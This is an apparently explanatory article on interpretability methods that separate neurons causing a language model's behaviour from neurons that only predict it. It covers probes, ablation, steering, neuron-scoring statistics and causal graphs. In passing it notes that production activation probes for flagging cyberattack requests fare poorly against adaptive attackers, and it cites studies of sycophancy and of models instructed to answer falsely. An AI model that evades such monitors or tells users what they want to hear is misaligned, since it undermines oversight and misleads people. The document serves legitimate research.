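# Telling neurons that cause a model's behaviour from neurons that only predict it

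## Neurons that predict a behaviour and neurons that produce it

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Much of its computation happens in neurons, small units that each turn the text so far into a single number. A mid-sized model has several hundred thousand of them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, often single out a few neurons as the ones "for" a behaviour because those neurons are active when the behaviour occurs. The behaviour might be refusing a request, writing in a certain style, or hallucinating (stating something false as though it were fact).

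Suppose a neuron is active whenever a model is about to hallucinate. The neuron may cause the hallucination, pass on a signal that began in an earlier neuron, or only reflect activity elsewhere in the network, as a falling barometer reflects the weather that brings a storm. Such neurons are usually called drivers, mediators and read-outs, respectively. Recording the neuron's activity isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because in each one the activity rises before the model hallucinates. To tell them apart, one has to change the neuron's activity and see whether the behaviour changes too.

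### What a neuron computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In Pythia-6.9B, a research model with openly available weights, each vector has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers.

A layer consists of two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block, also called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), then works on each token position separately. Neither block replaces the vector at a position. Each computes an update and adds it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

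r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the vector after layer i, a(i) is the output of the attention block and m(i) that of the MLP. The name for this running sum is the residual stream. Layers have no other channel between them, so a neuron in layer 5 can affect layer 20 only through what it adds to the stream.

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show, the output of the whole block is a plain sum over its neurons, and each neuron contributes its activation, a single number, times a vector of its own that never changes. In older models the activation depends on one comparison between the stream and an input vector. Most recent families, among them Llama, Gemma and Qwen, use a gated version with two comparisons:

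a_j = act(gate_j · x) × (up_j · x)

Neuron j then adds a_j × w_j to the stream. The vector x is the stream vector after a rescaling step, and the dot products measure how far x points in the directions gate_j and up_j. The function act leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Training fixes gate_j, up_j and w_j, so only a_j varies with the text once the model is in use.

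In Llama and Qwen, act is SiLU, so if gate_j · x is 3 and up_j · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If gate_j · x is −3 instead, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is about −0.3. If gate_j · x is 3 but up_j · x is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its vector from the stream instead of adding it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress this last case because it means that an "active" neuron can be in more than one state. A neuron also has a separate activation at every token, so describing a whole text with one number requires a rule for combining them. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the average over all tokens, which is simple but can let a strongly negative value at one token cancel a strongly positive one at another.

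One reason to study neurons rather than arbitrary entries of the residual stream is that the function act applies to each hidden unit separately. This gives training some incentive to line up meaningful quantities with single units, which the stream lacks. But the incentive is weak. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found many neurons in early layers that respond to large collections of unrelated phrases, and findings like this led much of the field to look for other units of analysis. More recent results from Arora and colleagues are more favourable to neurons. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as whether the model prefers "are" or "is" after "The parents", and found that about 200 neurons could reproduce the model's preference almost fully with the remaining neurons held at their average activations.

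### Turning a behaviour into a number

After the last layer the model multiplies the final stream vector by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary. The result is a score for each possible next token, called its logit, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum as well. Leaving aside one more rescaling, the share that neuron j contributes directly to the logit of token t is

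a_j × (w_j · u_t)

where u_t is the matrix column for t. That is only the direct route. Every later layer also receives a_j × w_j as part of its input, and what it adds to the stream may change as a result. A neuron can therefore matter a great deal to an answer although its own vector favours no particular word. It can also be active before every hallucination and not matter at all, if its vector favours none of the candidate words and the later layers would have produced much the same output without it.

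An experiment on a behaviour needs a number that stands for the behaviour. Where the behaviour comes down to a choice between two tokens, the usual number is the logit difference, or margin: the logit of one token minus the logit of the other. (A single logit means little, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.) Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, works with questions that take two steps to answer. One of them concerns *The Lion King*; its answer is "Scar", and the way to it leads through "Simba". The margin is then

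m = logit("Scar") − logit("Simba")

and the effect of interfering with a set of neurons is the drop in m, divided by the value that m had before. An effect of 0.5 means that half of the model's preference for "Scar" has gone. Above 1, the model prefers "Simba".

Hallucination in the ordinary sense can't be reduced to a choice between two tokens, so researchers mostly count how often it happens. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked each model 500 trivia questions and compared its answers with the accepted ones. A rate like this is closer to what people care about than the margin between two tokens, but it is coarser, because an intervention can shift the margin on every question without shifting it enough to change the rate.

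### Observing a model and intervening on it

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations, such as whether the answer being generated will be false. Probing does not change the model. A sparse probe may use only a few neurons, and papers often present those as the neurons tied to the label.

The other basic methods change the model while it runs. Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and measures how the behaviour metric changes. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to test whether the behaviour transfers with it. Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 neurons while Qwen3-1.7B processed the easier question of who the main character of *The Lion King* is, then patched them into the run on the two-step question. The model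 then answered "Simba". Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer on any question in any of the three models he tested.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, at a chosen strength, to push the behaviour one way. The vector is often a direction found with a probe. Many studies also use features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in place of neurons. An SAE is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activation vectors from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, which researchers can probe, ablate or steer with much as they would a neuron.

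In the notation of causal inference the difference between the two kinds of method is short. Write h for an activation and y for whether the model refuses a request, the example that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, work through. A successful probe establishes that

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

or in words, that knowing the activation improves one's guess about refusal. An intervention asks about p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of refusal once someone has set the activation to h′ by hand. The first can hold while setting h has no effect whatever. An earlier layer might register, say, that the request mentions weapons, and this could raise the activation and separately lead to the refusal.

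Papers do not always distinguish neurons that predict a behaviour from neurons that produce it. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods support. Their count relies on the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it measures loose wording, not false results. Loose wording still matters because readers who want to act on a claim have only its wording to rely on.

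### What monitoring needs and what editing needs

How much this distinction matters depends on what the neuron is used for. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) separates uses of interpretability that change a model's output, such as editing its weights or steering it, from uses that change what people do with the output, such as deciding when to trust an answer or pass a question to another system. A neuron that only predicts the behaviour is enough for the second kind of use.

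Monitoring is the clearest case in which activations only need to predict a behaviour, whether or not they cause it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind trained on the activations of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The model computes its activations anyway, so running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model check each request. The best arrangement they found uses the probe first, letting through requests with low scores, flagging those with high scores, and sending only the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to the second model. The work informed probes that now run in the public versions of Gemini.

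A monitor of this kind depends on the correlation holding. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the probes were redesigned, and their methods did little against attackers who adapt to the probe. How well probes work on their own is also unsettled. The best ones in the Gemini study roughly matched a language model prompted to do the same job, but *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes as generally less accurate than such classifiers, which is why developers tend to pair the two.

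Several recent experiments found that a very good predictor of a behaviour can be of little use for changing it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases, of which 144 contained a medical hazard. The model's answers caught 65 of the hazards. A linear probe on its activations did far better, with an AUROC of 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 0.5.) They also found 3,695 SAE features with a statistically significant link to hazards. But setting the 20 most strongly linked features to their typical level in the caught hazards corrected none of the 79 misses. The best steering vector corrected 19 of them and made 4 correct answers wrong.

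The probe's score may somewhat overstate how well the model distinguishes hazardous cases from harmless ones. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe that could only tell physician-written text from real patient messages would score about 0.83. Even so, the features predicted hazards but had no effect on the model's behaviour.

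Roy and colleagues tested hallucination in seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. They found the direction in which activations before false answers differ from those before correct ones, then shifted the activations along it at six strengths. No false answer became correct. They leave open whether the direction only accompanies hallucination or whether steering at one layer and one token position was too crude. Correction is also a demanding test, because steering cannot supply a fact that a small model never learned. A fairer test might be whether the model stopped asserting the falsehood.

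*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) avoids that difficulty by measuring the logit margin in Pythia models of six sizes at eight stages of training. Probes could predict the label almost perfectly from the earliest stage. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering equally hard in a random direction. All of these studies concern directions or SAE features, not single neurons. In other work steering has succeeded, for example in making models refuse. So a predictor is sometimes a cause, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it is one.

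Explaining a model, like editing it, requires knowing what causes its behaviour, because "the model hallucinated because of this neuron" is a causal claim. A read-out cannot support that claim, but it can still be useful. In the larger models that Roy and colleagues tested, a probe could predict false answers before the first word appeared, though with modest accuracy (the AUROC was about 0.63 for Qwen 2.5 7B). The model's confidence in its own words was the better detector in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, but it can be measured only after the model starts to answer. A neuron that merely reflects a coming hallucination could give the same early warning as the probe. If a developer mistakes that neuron for the cause and sets it to zero, the model will hallucinate as before, and any monitor that relied on the neuron will stop working.

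## How probes and correlation scores select neurons

Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, has 348,160 neurons, so researchers have to search automatically for the few that go with a behaviour. They collect examples with and without the behaviour and label them. They record each neuron's activation on each example and score the neuron by how well its activation separates the two groups. Then they keep the k neurons with the highest scores, train a probe on those alone, and test it on examples they had set aside to measure how well those neurons predict the label.

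### Labels and recordings

A label such as "this text is French" comes with the data, but researchers can label a behaviour only after the model has produced it. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, had Gemma answer each question ten times with some randomness. They labelled a question hallucinated if none of the ten answers matched the accepted one and faithful if all ten did, and discarded the rest. This gives clean labels but removes the borderline questions, where a detector would probably be most useful.

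The examples without the behaviour matter as much as those with it. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for neurons that respond to politicians. A neuron that responds to any person's name will score well if the comparison examples are random words, and a neuron that responds to politics in general will score well if they are the names of other people. To guard against this kind of error, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, paired each false answer with a true answer about the same kind of fact, so that a neuron could not score well merely by responding to a kind of fact that the model often gets wrong.

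A neuron has an activation at every token, so researchers must choose where to read it. Derogar Odolou and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), who studied made-up references in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, averaged the activations over the tokens of one field, such as the list of authors. Averages are less specific, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that an average cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to French from one that responds only to French nouns.

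The choice of token position can change the list of selected neurons almost completely. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues ranked neurons in four models by how well they predicted wrong answers to medical questions (*Readable but Not Controllable*, 2026). At most about three of the top 50 neurons at one position were also in the top 50 at another, although probes predicted wrong answers about equally well at each position. A list of "hallucination neurons" therefore applies, at best, only to the position where the neurons were ranked.

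Searches also differ in how they treat layers. Some rank all of a model's neurons together, while others fit a separate probe to each layer and report the best one. In the second case, using the same examples to choose the layer and measure the probe makes the reported score slightly too high.

### Four ways to score a neuron

Let x_ij be the activation of neuron j on example i, and call the examples with the behaviour positive and the others negative. The simplest score is the difference of means:

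s_j = | mean of x_ij over positives − mean of x_ij over negatives |

The difference in activation between the two groups takes almost no time to compute, but it depends on scale. A neuron with very large activations can show a large difference even when the two groups overlap almost entirely. Derogar Odolou and colleagues multiply the difference by the length of w_j, the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, so that the score reflects the size of the neuron's contribution to the stream. They also replace the activation with the activation minus gate_j · x. The CETT score, common in work on hallucination, also divides by the size of the whole layer's output.

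The AUROC of a single neuron treats its activation as if it were the output of a probe. Rank all examples by activation, from lowest to highest, and let R_j be the sum of the ranks of the n1 positives. With n0 negatives,

AUROC_j = (R_j − n1(n1 + 1)/2) / (n1 × n0)

Suppose the activation is 5, 4 and 2 on three hallucinated answers, and 3 and 1 on two correct ones. The hallucinated answers have ranks 5, 4 and 2, which sum to 11, so the AUROC is (11 − 6)/6, or 0.83. This means that the hallucinated answer has the higher activation in five of the six pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so their scale no longer matters. Vankadaru and colleagues take the larger of AUROC_j and 1 − AUROC_j, so that a neuron with lower activations on hallucinated answers can also score highly.

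With so many neurons, some will score well by luck. If 10,000 neurons are unrelated to each other and to the label, and there are 50 examples of each kind, the best neuron should score about 0.73. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, checks for this by scoring each neuron again with randomly sampled tokens in place of the tokens that carry the concept. This gives the score a neuron can reach by chance.

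Neither the difference of means nor the AUROC is suited to a neuron that is strongly positive in some hallucinations and strongly negative in others, as gated neurons can be. Information gain can pick it up. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, sort the activations into eight bins with equally many examples and compute

IG_j = H(Y) − Σ_b P(b) × H(Y | b)

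Here H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures in bits how uncertain it is, P(b) is the share of examples in bin b, and H(Y | b) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows that the activation falls in that bin. If half the examples are positive, H(Y) is 1 bit. A neuron whose two lowest and two highest bins hold all the positives has an information gain of 1 bit, the maximum, but an AUROC of only 0.5. The drawback is that bins with few examples make the estimate noisy. (Kadir and colleagues apply the formula to single entries of an attention head's output, which they call neurons. It works the same way for MLP neurons.)

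All three scores treat each neuron on its own, so the top of the ranking can fill up with neurons that carry the same information. A probe trained on all neurons at once takes the overlap into account. With labels y_i of +1 and −1, an L1-penalised logistic regression chooses weights β_j and a constant c to minimise

Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i (c + Σ_j β_j x_ij))) + λ Σ_j |β_j|

The first sum is small when the probe gives the right labels with confidence. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. A neuron's weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would lower the first sum by more than λ per unit of weight. In the Gemma experiments of Cavus and colleagues, only 4 to 10 of the 348,160 neurons had nonzero weights. The absolute value of the weight is the neuron's score.

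### k-sparse probing

The pipeline took its present form in 2023, when Gurnee and colleagues introduced k-sparse probing. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most k neurons. The best k are hard to find because there are so many combinations. One layer of Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 neurons, so there are about ten billion billion possible sets of five. Ranking neurons by a score and taking the top k avoids searching through these sets, but it doesn't guarantee finding the best one.

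Gurnee and colleagues added two methods. Adaptive thresholding starts from a probe with many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest, and repeats until k remain. Optimal sparse probing uses an algorithm that can prove no other set of k neurons does better. They ran it only on the 50 neurons with the largest difference of means in each layer, and it often hit its one-minute limit before completing the proof.

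They compared selection methods on more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, the largest of which is small by today's standards. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged examples that are positive) with recall (the share of positives that the probe flags). A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. Mutual information is the same quantity as information gain, estimated here without bins.

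| Selection method | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The choice of score made little difference, and even eight random neurons did fairly well. L1 was slightly behind the difference of means with one neuron and slightly ahead with eight. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeated this comparison with concepts that tend to occur together and found the opposite order. L1 did better with few neurons, and the difference of means generally overtook it between five and ten, so no score seems to be best for all purposes.

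In one of the 2023 case studies, three neurons in the same early layer respond to the phrase "social security", but each also responds to many unrelated phrases. Only the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, so it would be wrong to call any one of them the neuron for the phrase. Another case study found neurons that are active almost only in French text. Setting one of them to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised prediction loss on French by 8 per cent and hardly affected other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent.

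An intervention supported the probe's result for French, but not for neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their occupation or whether they are alive. Ablating these neurons one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an earlier part of the network may have computed the fact, so that the neurons only respond to it, or that other neurons may compensate for the loss. They also looked for a "falsehood" neuron and did not find one. Their probe for false statements kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons, when it was right 90 per cent of the time.

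They cautioned that probing "offers limited insight into causation" and is very sensitive to quirks of the dataset. For example, one neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) later applied k-sparse probing to SAE features in *A is for Absorption*. They raised k from 1 to 15 to find out whether an SAE had split one concept over several features. In one SAE, predicting whether a word starts with L was much easier at k = 2 than at k = 1, because one feature responds to the lower-case letter and another to the capital.

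### Why L1 chooses arbitrarily among similar neurons

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have the same activation x on every example. The probe's output then depends only on the sum of their weights, because β_1 x + β_2 x = (β_1 + β_2) x. Call the best sum β and take it to be positive. Every pair of weights with this sum predicts equally well, so only the penalty can decide between them. Under L1, any split into two non-negative parts costs the same:

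λ(|β_1| + |β_2|) = λ(β_1 + β_2) = λβ

The probe can give all the weight to neuron 1, all of it to neuron 2, or 30 per cent to one and 70 per cent to the other. Which solution the program returns depends on details such as the order in which it goes through the neurons. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead. If the weights are β/2 + d and β/2 − d, then

β_1² + β_2² = β²/2 + 2d²

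This is lowest when d is zero, so each neuron gets β/2.

Real neurons are rarely identical, but near-duplicates cause much the same problem. L1 tends to select whichever neuron fits the sample slightly better, which may change from one sample to another. It also favours neurons with larger activations. If neuron 2's activation is always 1.1 times that of neuron 1, neuron 2 gets all the weight, because it gives the same prediction with a smaller L1 penalty. Rescaling all activations to the same spread removes this bias, but the choice between the two neurons is then arbitrary.

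Statisticians knew of the problem long before anyone probed language models. According to the review *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), Zou and Hastie showed in 2005 that strictly convex penalties, such as L2, tend to keep correlated variables together, while L1 does not. They proposed the elastic net, which adds the L1 and L2 penalties. *Random lasso* (2011) states that L1 should select different members of a correlated group when it is applied to several datasets from the same source.

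This suggests a simple test, the bootstrap, which involves drawing new training sets at random from the original, with repeats allowed, running the selection on each, and comparing the resulting lists of neurons. Cavus and colleagues did this with five resamples, as one of five checks they propose for such claims. They measured agreement by the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.47 for trivia questions, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for questions from web searches. Two lists of ten neurons with an index of 0.47 share about six.

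They also found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with some neuron that L1 had left out. When they refitted the probe with an L2 penalty and took the same number of top neurons, these included at most a quarter of the L1 selection. These counts are small, and at a correlation of 0.7 one neuron accounts for only about half of the other's variance. It would also help to know how many randomly chosen neurons correlate this strongly with another neuron. Still, the results fit the derivation well and make it hard to argue that only the selected neurons carry the signal.

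Whether a probe selects the same neurons in every resample does not show whether those neurons affect the behaviour. A neuron that only predicts the behaviour can be selected every time, and L1 regularisation can drop a neuron that causes the behaviour in favour of one whose activation closely tracks it. Two neurons with the same activation may also add different vectors to the residual stream, and the probe does not use those vectors.

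Randomly chosen neurons often predict almost as well as selected ones, which is another reason to doubt claims of uniqueness. Vankadaru and colleagues found that selection helped mainly with fewer than about 50 neurons and made no difference from about 300. In Llama 3.1 8B, 500 random neurons from the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.859, against 0.863 for the best probe. On the data that Derogar Odolou and colleagues used for selection, several thousand random neurons slightly outperformed equally many top-ranked ones in all three models, perhaps because the top-ranked ones largely duplicate each other. Selection did help with small sets on trivia questions, where the selected neurons beat the average for random neurons from the same layers at every size from 4 to 256. A few selected neurons can therefore predict hallucination, but other neurons also carry predictive information.

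Chen and colleagues try to avoid arbitrary choices by combining the elastic net with stability selection, which repeats the search on many resamples of the data and keeps the neurons that recur. With L1 alone, two interchangeable neurons might each appear in half of the resamples, so a rule that keeps only neurons selected most of the time would discard both. The elastic net helps because it tends to select the two together.

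### Control tasks

A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from what the model represents. If the activations identify the current word, a flexible probe can simply memorise the label that goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "cat", say, might always count as an adverb. Knowledge of grammar is no help here, and the probe can only memorise. They then define

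selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2 per cent right on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have come close to its score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

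In a control task, each word needs to keep the same random tag every time it occurs, because if every input occurred only once and had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on held-out examples, however good it was at memorising. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) leaves out this requirement and describes a control task simply as one with random labels for the inputs. In a study of hallucination, where most questions occur once, the random label would have to be assigned to something that recurs, such as the subject of the question.

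A large selectivity makes it unlikely that memorising explains the probe's score. However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. For example, the word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the activations came from a random model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and selectivity does not fully separate their effects.

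A probe on k neurons has only k weights and a constant, so memorising is less of a concern when k is small. The larger risk comes from the search, because picking ten neurons out of 350,000 can easily turn up some that match the label only by chance in that sample. The test examples must therefore be kept out of both scoring the neurons and training the probe. Derogar Odolou and colleagues ranked the neurons afresh for each split of their data, kept all rewordings of a fact on the same side of the split, and then tested the selected neurons on two other sets of questions. These precautions don't help if the label correlates with something irrelevant throughout the data, as it did with authorship in Basu and colleagues' patient cases.

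### Scores use recordings only

All four scores use only recorded activations and labels. Computing them doesn't involve changing an activation and rerunning the model. Kadir and colleagues make this point about information gain, whose formula has no term for the model's output probabilities, and they also rank neurons by ablation.

Suppose we replace w_j, the vector that a high-scoring neuron in the last layer adds to the stream, with another vector of the same length that favours none of the candidate answers. If we then run the model on the same texts with the same labels, every neuron's activation is unchanged, because w_j takes effect only after the last activations are recorded. All four scores therefore stay the same, although the neuron has lost whatever influence it had on the choice between the answers.

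Scores can also miss neurons that cause the model's behaviour. A neuron that is equally active whether or not the model hallucinates gets a score near zero, even if the model could not answer at all without it. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of models that judge cognitive impairment from speech, leaves out such neurons when it selects by how often each one is active. But it uses that statistic only to choose candidates, and uses interventions to establish which are important.

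*A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) is less careful about the difference between predicting a behaviour and causing it. The researchers used a probe's weights to choose about 3 per cent of what they call MLP neurons, which they retrained to make a model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). They describe these neurons as both the "most predictive" of sycophancy and the "most responsible" for it, but the probe's weights are evidence only that the neurons are predictive.

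## Drivers, mediators and read-outs in a causal graph

Researchers studying an open model can access its weights as well as its activations, so they have every equation by which some activations determine others. In causal inference, such a set of equations is called a structural causal model. Treating a language model as one gives exact meanings to "effect", "driver" and "mediator", and makes it easier to see which experiments could establish each.

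### The forward pass as a causal model

A structural causal model has two kinds of variables. Exogenous variables are set outside the model. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes it from other variables, called its parents. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies this scheme to a transformer. The prompt is the exogenous variable, the activations and logits are endogenous, and the weights fix the equations. A forward pass, which is one run of the transformer from prompt to logits, solves the equations in order. Randomness enters only afterwards, if the next token is sampled from the resulting probabilities.

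A causal graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it helps determine. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls X a parent of Z if changing X changes Z under at least one setting of all the other variables. That setting need not be one that a real prompt produces. By this definition, almost every neuron in a transformer has an arrow to almost everything the model computes later, because all layers share the residual stream. The graph alone therefore rules out little, and most of the work is measuring how large the effects are on the prompts one cares about.

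An intervention, written do(Z = z′), replaces the equation for Z with the constant z′. This removes the arrows into Z, since Z no longer depends on its parents, but keeps the arrows out of Z, and the model recomputes everything downstream. For example, setting neuron j to zero is written do(a_j = 0).

In medicine or economics, researchers usually have to guess the causal graph, and can intervene on only a few variables, at some cost. McGrath and colleagues point out that in a neural network, by contrast, the causal model is known down to the last parameter, and researchers can read every variable and intervene as often as they like. But there are very many variables, and most have no obvious meaning. Geiger and colleagues note that, in a sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. We still lack a description that a person can understand.

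### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let Y be the behaviour metric, u the prompt, and z the value that neuron Z takes when the model runs normally. The total effect of changing Z to z′ is

TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

Everything downstream of Z is free to respond, so this is what an ordinary ablation measures. For the direct effect, one changes Z but holds all other variables at the values they had in the normal run:

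DE = Y(u | do(Z = z′, others = normal)) − Y(u)

The indirect effect reverses the arrangement. Z keeps its normal value, while the others take the values they had when Z was ablated:

IE = Y(u | do(Z = z, others = ablated)) − Y(u)

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect if Y is a weighted sum of the variables, but otherwise they may not. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) illustrates the difference between total and direct effects with three nodes, where A affects B directly and also through C. Changing A itself gives its total effect on B. The direct effect comes from changing only the value that B receives from A, while C still receives A's true value.

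A neuron's direct effect on a logit is the change in its direct contribution, which equals the change in its activation multiplied by w_j · u_t when the final rescaling step is held fixed. Only neurons at the token position where the model makes its prediction can have a direct effect, because neurons at earlier positions can influence that prediction only through attention.

McGrath and colleagues measured direct and total effects for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the effects of ablating very late layers were almost entirely direct. Ranking neurons by their direct contribution to the answer therefore tends to miss the early ones, where a behaviour may well begin.

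Papers use the terms "indirect effect" and "total effect" differently. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt as the cause and the neuron as lying between the prompt and the output. They call the change in Y from intervening on the neuron its indirect effect. McGrath and colleagues call the same number, apart from the sign, the total effect. A neuron's reported "indirect effect" may therefore come from a plain ablation that doesn't separate one path from another.

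### What makes a neuron a driver

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller and colleagues describe the whole field of interpretability as a search for mediators. Every component between prompt and output is a candidate, and the researcher must choose which to keep in a smaller graph that explains the behaviour. Keeping the whole network would be faithful but useless as an explanation. The goal is therefore to find the smallest set of components that accounts for the behaviour over the widest range of inputs, does little else, and stays faithful to what the model computes.

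On this view, any neuron that affects the behaviour is a mediator, since its activation ultimately comes from the prompt. A neuron can therefore be called a driver only relative to a set of neurons under study. A driver affects the behaviour, and its signal does not come from another neuron in the set. If the signal does come from one, the neuron is a mediator. A read-out predicts the behaviour but does not affect it.

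A driver may turn out to be a mediator if researchers add an earlier neuron to the set, even though its own effect hasn't changed. A neuron can also be partly both, when some of its signal comes from another neuron in the set and some from elsewhere. "No effect" is also an idealisation. In practice, researchers usually find an effect they can't distinguish from that of random neurons, as with the hallucination neurons that Vankadaru and colleagues selected.

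Many papers call any unit with an effect a driver. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, contrast "causal drivers" with "diagnostic readouts" among the SAE features of Gemma 2 9B. The model was instructed to answer falsely when asked whether statements were true. When the researchers ablated 16 features that ranked high both in a truth probe's weights and in their estimated influence on the answer, 13 per cent of the answers flipped. Ablating 16 features that ranked high only in the probe flipped 6 per cent, against 1 per cent for random features, so even these "readouts" had some effect. All the features came from one layer at one token, where none can pass a signal to another, so every feature with an effect is a driver relative to that set. The experiment was not designed to test whether earlier features supplied the signal.

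Other uses of these terms differ more. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering to test whether representations linked to jealousy "drive" a model's behaviour, which again shows only that there is an effect. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a unit's "drivers" are the upstream components that feed it, regardless of the unit's own effect on the output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses "readout" for a last-layer MLP that accounts for about 62 per cent of a trigger's causal effect, which is nearly the opposite of using it for a neuron with no causal effect. Such labels are a poor guide unless one also checks which intervention was used to support them.

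### Three neurons with identical activations

A small invented example shows how neurons can be indistinguishable to a probe and yet have different effects. Let u be 1 if a request mentions a weapon and 0 if it doesn't. The model has three neurons of interest, D in layer 5 and M and R in layer 10, and it refuses the request when Y is above zero:

D = u

M = D

R = D

Y = 2M + D − 1.5

All three activations equal u. When u is 1, Y is 1.5 and the model refuses, and when u is 0, Y is −1.5 and the model complies. Each neuron alone predicts refusal perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. All three also have the same difference of means, and the L1 penalty in a probe doesn't favour any of them.

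More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help. If R replaced M in the last equation, every activation and every refusal would be the same as before, but R would now have the effect and M would have none. More generally, Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all structural causal models, observations don't determine the effects of interventions, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts. Their theorem applies to someone who has only the observations, but an interpretability researcher can also change one of the equations and run them again.

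The table gives the result for a request that mentions a weapon.

| Neuron set to zero | D | M | R | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
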